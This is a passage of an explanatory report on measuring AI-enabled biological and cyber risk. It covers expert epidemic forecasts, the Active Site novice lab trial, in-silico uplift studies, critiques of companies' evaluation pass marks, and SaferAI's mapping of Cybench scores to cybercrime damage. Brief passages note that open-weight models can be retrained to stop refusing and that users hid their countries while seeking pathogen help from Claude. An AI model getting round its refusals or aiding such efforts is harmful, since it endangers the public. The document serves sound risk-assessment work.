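In the second and third rows, the median is lower for the influenza scenario than for the VCT score, although the influenza scenario should be at least as alarming. An AI system that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus has already changed what people can do, whereas a VCT score only suggests that it might. Some experts must have given the VCT score the higher number, since the influenza median would otherwise be at least as high. The difference is small and may be noise, but it may also mean that some experts took a strong VCT score as a sign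 of wider progress in AI, with dangers well beyond troubleshooting experiments.

The safeguards in the last row apply together. AI companies would prevent users from getting around their models' refusals and would keep the models' weights (the files needed to run them) private. Companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order would have to check their customers and orders. These measures lowered the estimated risk by 0.85 percentage points, about 90% of the 0.95 points that AI had added. They also brought the estimate close to its starting point in a milder scenario where AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

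Part of this package would be hard to put in place now because developers still release strong models with open weights, such as the one in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The 0.4% therefore applies to a stricter policy than the one in force.

These medians don't show how much the experts disagreed, and the institute's error bars show only how far each median might have moved with a different sample of experts. A later survey by the same institute gives a better idea of the spread. A quarter of its respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. A fivefold change in the median is modest compared with that 200-fold range, which leaves out the most extreme half of the answers.

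### The milestone arrives early

Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. No such team had been tested when they made their forecasts, so nobody knew how well one would do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, explains that the size of the increase in risk prompted the researchers to find out. Working with SecureBio, they compared AI with the best of five teams of virologists and found that o3 had matched it by April 2025, only months after the forecasts. AI had probably also reached a second milestone in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

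The forecasters were off by more than five years on a test that models were already doing well on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, would have beaten the median individual virologist, but SecureBio didn't run the comparison until later. Many of the specialists probably knew more about laboratories than about recent AI models, and the superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

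This error also affects the 0.3% estimate. Forecasters who expected the milestone after 2030 mostly assumed that AI would not yet match expert virologists in 2028. By their own reasoning, they should have raised the estimate once AI reached the milestone.

### Cause or sign

The forecast's condition has come true, but whether the risk is now 1.5% a year depends on whether the forecasters saw the milestone as a cause of the danger or only as a sign of faster progress.

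If they thought of it as a cause, 1.5% is roughly the right figure now, though its early arrival raises the risk slightly because people have longer to misuse the models before the end of 2028. Several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025, which should have reduced the figure since then.

If the forecasters took passing the test as a sign of fast AI progress, their higher risk estimate reflects the faster progress they had to imagine for AI to pass by early 2026 instead of after 2030. But AI can also pass early because the test was easier than it looked, and that would be no reason for alarm.

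An invented forecaster shows how much this matters. She thinks one of three things is true:

| | Probability | Chance that AI passes by early 2026 | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress, hard test | 90% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Very fast progress | 7% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary progress, easy test | 3% | 90% | 0.15% |

Her overall risk estimate is the weighted average:

0.90 × 0.15% + 0.07 × 2.3% + 0.03 × 0.15% ≈ 0.3%

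To get her estimate on the assumption that AI passes, she weights each row by how likely it is to be true and to produce a pass:

- Ordinary progress, hard test: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009
- Very fast progress: 0.07 × 0.90 = 0.063
- Ordinary progress, easy test: 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027

The weights add up to 0.099, so she gives a pass about a 10% chance. Her conditional estimate is:

(0.009 × 0.15% + 0.063 × 2.3% + 0.027 × 0.15%) / 0.099 ≈ 1.5%

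Her estimates match both of the study's medians, although passing the test adds nothing to the risk in any of her three rows. If she later learns that AI passed because the test was easy, her estimate falls to 0.15%, half her starting estimate. If she learns instead that progress is very fast, her estimate rises to 2.3%.

There is evidence both that the test was easy and that progress was fast. Individual experts scored lower than SecureBio had expected, which suggests that the human standard was less demanding than forecasters had assumed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also reports that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice during a laboratory trial, although o3 had already matched the virologists by then. The evidence for fast progress is that VCT scores have kept rising since o3, and AI has progressed faster than forecast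 in many other fields.

The distinction matters for policy too. Removing virology papers from a model's training data to lower its VCT score would make an epidemic less likely if the ability itself is dangerous, but not if the score is only a sign of rapid progress. The forecasts about safeguards are easier to interpret, because forecasters were asked to assume that AI had already helped people make a virus and then estimate what a particular policy would do about it.

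### A later survey with the same median

Some months after April 2025, the institute ran a survey in connection with a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the views of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before they learned the trial's results, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. If they had simply applied the 1.5%, the median should have been much higher.

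This doesn't show that passing the milestone had no effect, because the two surveys sampled different groups. Nearly 40% of the later group were superforecasters, while the 0.3% from the earlier study is for experts alone. The later survey also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage, even if it killed fewer than 100,000 people. A broader event should get a higher probability, so if the same people had answered both questions consistently, an unchanged median would mean they had become slightly less worried about epidemics with over 100,000 deaths.

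Still, a fivefold rise would probably have shown up despite these differences. The respondents may not have known that AI had passed the milestone, or they may have decided that the VCT meant less than the earlier group had thought. They may also have counted on the new safeguards. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because the institute did not ask the same people the same questions before and after the milestone. Doing so would have been the best test of whether the conditional forecasts matched how people would react.

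### Asking AI models for the forecast

In September 2026 the institute started collecting forecasts of this kind from AI models, which can answer far more questions than a human panel and can do so repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that runs every week. Each model searches the web and gives probabilities with a short explanation. At launch the dashboard took the median of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

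AIRO covers biological risk, including human-caused epidemics, under yet another definition. It treats $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, compared with $1 trillion in the later survey. An outbreak that killed 20,000 people and cost $300 billion would meet AIRO's definition but not the one in either of the institute's surveys. The 0.3% from those surveys is therefore not directly comparable with AIRO's epidemic forecasts, which change from week to week.

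At launch, the institute gave most prominence to far larger disasters, which kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists these medians from September 10:

| | Within 12 months | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% |
| Catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause | 0.01% | 0.47% |

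A steady risk of 0.01% a year would add up to only about 0.04% by the end of 2030, not 0.47%. Either the models predict that the danger from AI will grow very quickly, or their answers for different periods are inconsistent.

AIRO also collects conditional forecasts, but it ties them to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. When the forecasts were conditioned on faster AI progress over six months, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A broad index is less likely than the VCT to jump because one test was easy. But it measures general progress, so it does not help determine how much danger comes from skill in virology.

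The institute argues that these forecasts deserve trust because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. That result is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within a reasonable time. It is as hard to establish for AI models as for people whether that skill carries over to disasters that have never happened.

### Why outcomes will not soon settle it

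Quiet years will do little to decide between 0.3% and 1.5%, just as they did little to separate the 1% and 0.1% forecasts of an AI-assisted attack in the earlier example. If the risk stays constant, the probability of five years without an epidemic is:

- at 0.3% a year: 0.997⁵ ≈ 98.5%
- at 1.5% a year: 0.985⁵ ≈ 92.7%

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one view over the other, is 92.7 / 98.5 ≈ 0.94. After five quiet years, someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible would give the higher one a 48.5% chance of being right. The evidence would favour the lower figure by ten to one only after about 190 quiet years.

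An epidemic in any given year would be much more informative. It would favour the higher figure by five to one, if investigators could show that people had caused it. That may be difficult, as the long dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows.

Even a perfect record of epidemics would not let us measure how much the milestone itself added to the risk. The original study's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are for two versions of 2028, and because AI passed the test in 2025, we can observe only the version in which it had passed.

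Evidence about earlier steps towards an attack arrives sooner. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. A risk estimate depends partly on how many people try, and such cases are evidence about that. But a company can count only the attempts it detects, so the count could rise because more people are trying or because its monitoring has improved.

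### The case for making the estimates

A probability that nobody can check may still be useful if it reveals a disagreement that vague words would hide. If two experts discover that one means 0.01% a year and the other means 1%, they can look for the assumption they disagree about.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) makes this easier by building an estimate from its parts. He considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. His calculation uses the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. In his main AI scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helps with planning an attack.

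By his estimate, the number of people capable of such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. He puts the chance that a science graduate tries in a given year at about 0.06 in a million, and the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic at 20%. Treating that graduate as typical of the whole group gives:

981,000 × 0.06 / 1,000,000 × 20% ≈ 1.2% a year

His full simulation gives 1.0%, up from 0.15% without AI help. Critics who find this too high can now say which input they think is wrong. Someone who thinks almost nobody wants to start an epidemic will object to the 0.06, and a virologist may object to the assumption that AI could enable 10% of science graduates to make a virus.

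Estimates can also help officials rank safeguards. If all the experts' probabilities were ten times too high, the package of AI safeguards and DNA checks would still remove about 90% of the added risk. A policymaker who doubts the absolute figures could reasonably give that proportion some weight, as long as the experts' errors affect all the scenarios similarly.

Some policies need an absolute number, however. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly by a figure of $100 billion. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year that he expects in his main AI scenario at about $100 billion and concludes that this would meet the definition. Without such an estimate, a company would still have to decide whether a capability crosses its threshold, but outsiders would find it harder to see how it had decided.

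### The case against relying on them

The strongest objection is that the forecasts rest on very little data. Biological attacks have been rare, and an event with a 0.3% annual probability happens about once in 330 years on average. No historical record is long enough to show whether the annual probability is 0.03%, 0.3% or 1%, particularly when the technology is changing.

Righetti acknowledges this uncertainty, giving a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13% a year for the risk with AI help. He also asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own. Their agreement adds only limited support, because they were responding to an analysis that contained his numbers. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism and on laboratory accidents have reached very different conclusions even when they used similar models.

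Estimates of small probabilities also vary widely with who is asked and exactly what they are asked. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts from the 2022 tournament into yearly risks of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of the world's population. For the years up to 2030, the yearly risk is about 0.04% based on the superforecasters' answers and 0.18% based on the specialists'.

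These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2025 study. A pandemic that kills 1% of humanity causes about 80 million deaths, 800 times the 100,000-death minimum in the later question, so it should be far less likely. Yet the specialists' 0.18% is more than half of the 0.3% that experts gave for the smaller event. If both were right, most human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths would go on to kill more than 80 million people. The tournament's specialists may have been more pessimistic than the experts of 2025, which would mean that the estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked.

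The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose three people give the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the later survey, which are 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%. Their median is 0.3%, their arithmetic mean is 0.44%, and their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 0.11%. The arithmetic mean is about four times the geometric mean, a difference almost as large as the one the VCT milestone made.

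The 1.5% is therefore better evidence about what experts found worrying in early 2025 than about the risk in 2028. It gave SecureBio and the institute good reason to check whether AI had already matched the virologists, and the safeguards the experts favoured are sensible across a wide range of risk estimates. But the forecasts aren't precise enough for a government to use the 1.5% to calculate how many lives a particular AI model puts at risk.

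## A laboratory trial of whether chatbots help novices

The 2025 epidemic forecasts depended on whether an untrained person can turn a model's good advice into working biology, which nobody had measured well. Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and let half of them use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported that the models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work. The trial is the largest of its kind. Most earlier public studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

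### How the trial worked

An uplift trial assigns people to groups at random, so talent and motivation should be about equal in both. If one group then does better than chance would explain, the AI is probably the reason. As is common, Active Site also guarded against bias by registering its main measure of success before the trial began and by not letting the staff who assessed the results know which group a sample came from.

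Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied subjects related to biology. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on the VCT. The companies' biological safety filters were off. The other group had search engines, videos and scientific papers, but could not use AI or ask anyone for help.

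Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, Active Site chose a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

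### Four successes against five

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Novices with AI were therefore about a fifth less likely to succeed in the trial, but the estimate is very uncertain. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is compatible with models that hinder novices, make no difference, or more than double their success rate.

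The trial's result is not compatible with a very large effect, because a fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of the four observed.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Success also required all three tasks, which makes a moderate benefit hard to see. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance at each task, independently of the others, and AI raises each chance to 48%:

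- without AI: 0.40³ ≈ 6.4%, or about 5 successes in a group of 77
- with AI: 0.48³ ≈ 11.1%, or 8 or 9 successes

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculate that at the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the overall success rate by more than 70%, and the trial would probably have missed an increase that large, so its results cannot show that AI has no effect.

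### Results on the separate tasks

More people succeeded at single tasks than at all three, so these results contain more information. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates, including those for a warm-up task and an extra measurement task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
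| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 63% of the others succeeded, and P fell to 0.025. The first P value deserves more weight because it includes everyone Active Site randomly assigned, whereas the people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks, which raises the odds that at least one result would look significant by chance.

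They then divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people did the steps in sequence, and anyone who started well is counted at several of them.

A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is less reliable than a planned one. But it uses far more of the data than the nine successes alone, and a modest benefit is the best reading of the trial as a whole.

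### A much larger effect on a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI had helped novices a great deal. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had models from the same generation as in Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference in results.

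Overall, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.5 times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
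| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

On the VCT, the novices' score rose more than fivefold and passed the experts' average. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. The VCT result is also based on only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, who answered all the written questions and switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next.

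These participants used ordinary versions of the models, and 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign that safeguards had made their work difficult. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered them. However, participants may not have mentioned every refusal, and many of the test questions were about legitimate science, which a model is unlikely to refuse to discuss.

### Why the two results differ

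On a question set, a novice can get credit by copying the model's answer without understanding it. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Much of the uplift on the computer tasks therefore came from novices passing on answers the models could produce alone. In a laboratory, the novice still has to turn the answer into a series of physical actions, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

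A written question also gives the model the information it needs, because an expert has described the experiment in the right terms and included the relevant image. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from models because they ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

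One task in the computer study showed no uplift. On a long virology design problem, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the method, and they think this meant participants only had to read the source, not search for it. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, and that advantage disappears when the comparison group already has it. The result is tentative, because participants accidentally received incomplete instructions and some models refused to answer.

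**Hands-on skill**, which biologists call tacit knowledge because it is learned by doing and hard to put into words, is the most familiar explanation. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. But Active Site's own results also cast doubt on this barrier, since 55% of novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that is supposed to require an experienced teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

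Bad advice also held novices back. When Rodriguez and colleagues went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, they found that many people had failed at assembling DNA before their hands-on skill mattered:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

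The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because it accepted any request that included the right pieces, even alongside several wrong ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The new count gives a success rate of up to 12 out of 29, or 41%, for the hands-on part. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Even so, choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could show a larger effect.

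How people used the models may also have affected their results. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped them. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

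A determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's 156 hours, which would give a slow learner time to catch up. But the attacker would also have to obtain an equipped laboratory and materials without attracting attention, whereas Active Site supplied them all. Active Site also separated the stages, so nobody had to use their own product from one stage in the next, and the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could make a virus from start to finish.

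### What forecasters expected

The 77 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey had also predicted the trial's results in advance. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
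| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the two success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists in the survey, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of Parry and colleagues' resampled data sets.

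The last column, however, shows that the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to what Hong and colleagues estimated by combining the tasks. A ratio of medians is a rough measure, but it suggests that the virologists mainly misjudged novices' abilities and were less wrong about the benefit of AI.

The trial is also much stronger evidence against the forecast success rate than against the forecast uplift. If each AI user had a 27% chance of success, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes in about one in a million trials. But the forecast uplift, a ratio of 2.25, is within the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Respondents could have been right that AI would roughly double the success rate while greatly overestimating how many people would succeed.

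The results changed the respondents' views of the wider danger only a little. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change was reasonable, because the trial could not exclude a moderate uplift and covered only one route to an outbreak.

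The institute also asked how a more alarming trial result would change respondents' estimates of the risk. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. Respondents therefore thought a fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on materials, intent and other factors. If half of all participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that a different group of experts gave for AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza virus.

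Respondents did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, with the middle half of the 2030 answers between 8% and 15%. In a group of 77, that would be five or six successes in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030. A trial of that size could hardly distinguish either number from the 2025 result, though it would easily detect the 25% scenario, with about 19 successes.

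The low forecasts may be an overcorrection. Respondents had just learned that their first answers were far too high, and they made their new forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures came from mistakes that newer models avoid. Forecasters had also underestimated AI on most earlier tests. But the low forecasts could still be right, because novices need practice even with better advice.

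### The pass marks in Anthropic's trial

Before Active Site's results appeared, AI companies relied on evidence that was easier to gather. Anthropic ran its own uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute, which compares AI companies' safety practices, listed no such trial for the other six companies it reviewed.

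Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it activated stronger safeguards as a precaution. It judged that Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, did not need them. The pass marks were important for the Sonnet 4 decision, because a mark that no model can reach would make any model look safe.

Epoch AI found one mark that may have been of this kind. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the internet-only group's score, which was 25%, and associated a fivefold uplift with significant additional risk:

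5 × 25% = 125%

If 100% is the highest possible score, uplift can be at most fourfold, and even a perfect plan would fall short of the mark. The mark could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the grading list. Epoch AI accepts that publishing the list might help an attacker, but the range of scores would reveal nothing dangerous.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, calls both this threshold and the one for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons "absurd". To reach the second threshold, a model had to at least match experts on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the level of concern. Yet a model exactly as good as the experts should beat them on only about half the questions, as Claude Opus 4 did, and expert-level advice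 would already be a large gain for a novice. Anthropic also warned that human grading made these scores unreliable, which is a reason not to rely on them as evidence of either danger or safety.

The same safety report set a much lower threshold for the VCT, where a model only had to match the experts' average. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and an older model had all passed it. Anthropic published little explanation of how it weighed the VCT, on which every recent model looked dangerous, against the other test, on which none did.

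A reader of Stein-Perlman's article defended high pass marks, arguing that tests exaggerate how useful models are in practice. Active Site's trial partly supports this, because models that outscored virologists gave novices at most a moderate advantage in the laboratory. This is a reason to set a high pass mark, but it can't justify one that is mathematically impossible to reach.

### Too weak to show danger, or too weak to show safety

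Critics have questioned the use of biological evaluations as evidence of both danger and safety. Epoch AI concluded in June 2025 that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Most were question sets or written exercises, so they left out manual skill and access to a laboratory. Stein-Perlman objects that companies use the same tests to claim safety. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat experts on three biology tests but did not explain why the model was still below its threshold for dangerous capability.

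Both complaints arise because it is hard to infer from a model's score how much it would help a real person. As with RepliBench, a low score is informative but a high one is ambiguous. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because evidence that serious help was plausible was enough to make safeguards sensible, even without proof of danger.

Laboratory trials help to close the gap, but slowly. METR (2026) published the lessons that one of Active Site's co-authors drew from the trial. Four people took more than a year to set it up, four new leading models appeared while it was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the co-author's estimates for two question sets, $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people who can run such a trial is a larger obstacle than the cost.

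The co-author proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with quick tests for each new model in between. The trials would show what a given test score means for a real user. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do for a model whose weights anyone can download. The company also cannot wait for the trial before starting work on safeguards, since these also take months to develop.

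Trials of novices also leave out people with biological training, who may matter most. They have less to learn, ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so AI might make them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. But experts are harder to recruit for trials, and there is no standard way to score an attempt at something new.

### Later trials

Anthropic has shifted its attention towards trained users. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial for its next safety level and drops the weapons acquisition trial with the disputed mark. In 2026, its safety report for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. AI clearly improved skilled people's planning,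 but this trial, like the 2025 trial, involved no laboratory work.

Reflection AI ran a trial before it released Beam, its open-weight model, in 2026. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, and graders checked their plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, another AI model, to find out whether releasing Beam would give people more help than they could already get. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion because the sample was small and included one extreme result. Comparing two models also can't show how much either improves on a search engine. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

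No published trial has yet repeated Active Site's experiment with 2026 models. Changes in laboratories could also make its results outdated. In *Nature*, a team in Shanghai described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that such systems reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its materials and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and nobody has measured how much it would help a novice.

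## Turning hacking-test scores into estimates of cybercrime damage

Even a perfect uplift trial would not show how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage each success will do. There is almost no record of biological attacks from which to estimate either. Cybercrime happens every day, and police forces, government agencies and security firms publish figures on it, so it is better suited to the whole calculation from test score to harm. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, attempted this calculation twice in 2025. A pilot in March covered one step of one attack, and a study in December covered nine kinds of attack.

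### How the calculation works

SaferAI starts from a risk model, which breaks a harmful scenario into steps and quantities that people can estimate separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure. The researchers choose a scenario by fixing the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They then write the expected damage per year as a product:

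expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker usually has to complete several steps in a row, so the chance of success is itself a product. For three steps:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 if steps 1 and 2 succeeded)

The conditions matter because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to get through the second.

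In an invented example, ten gangs each attack 20 companies a year. They get into the network 40% of the time. Once inside, they get their malware to work 25% of the time, and half of those attempts reach the data or money they were after. Each success costs the victim $5 million:

10 × 20 × (0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50) × $5 million = $50 million a year

The researchers first estimate every number for attackers who do not use AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and a security specialist checks the results. To test this check, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one specialist. He objected to all three, which is some evidence that the review catches gross errors.

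Experts then estimate the numbers again for attackers who have AI. For example, they estimate how likely a gang is to get its malware to work with a model that can solve a given exercise but none harder. A model counts as able to solve an exercise if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and the experts assume that it can also solve every easier one. Repeating the estimate for increasingly hard exercises gives a curve relating test performance to probability, from which anyone can later read off an estimate for a new model.

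SaferAI collects estimates from specialists, a process known as expert elicitation, using a protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with a group and then answers again. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically. In the full version, the experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values and say how confident they are that the truth lies between them, which helps reduce overconfidence.

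### The March 2025 pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a scenario in which a gang sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts made estimates only for the malware step. Its 25% chance of success without AI was an estimate by professional forecasters in another study, not a rate calculated from real attacks.

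The researchers chose Cybench because each of its exercises has a **first solve time**, the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. Models rarely solve an exercise with a long first solve time while failing those with shorter ones, so the times give a rough ranking by difficulty. The pilot used five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. Four other Cybench exercises had taken people longer, but they had less to do with malware.

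Seven of the 20 invited experts answered the question for all five exercises. The researchers excluded two of them who had misunderstood it. The results for the three hardest exercises therefore come from five people, who had 15 minutes for each exercise.

With models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35%. With a model that could solve all of Cybench, they put it at 40–65%. If nothing else in the formula changes, expected damage rises in the same proportion:

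| | Chance that the malware step succeeds | Expected damage, relative to no AI | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | 1 | $50 million |
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% | 1.2–1.4 | $60–70 million |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40–65% | 1.6–2.6 | $80–130 million |

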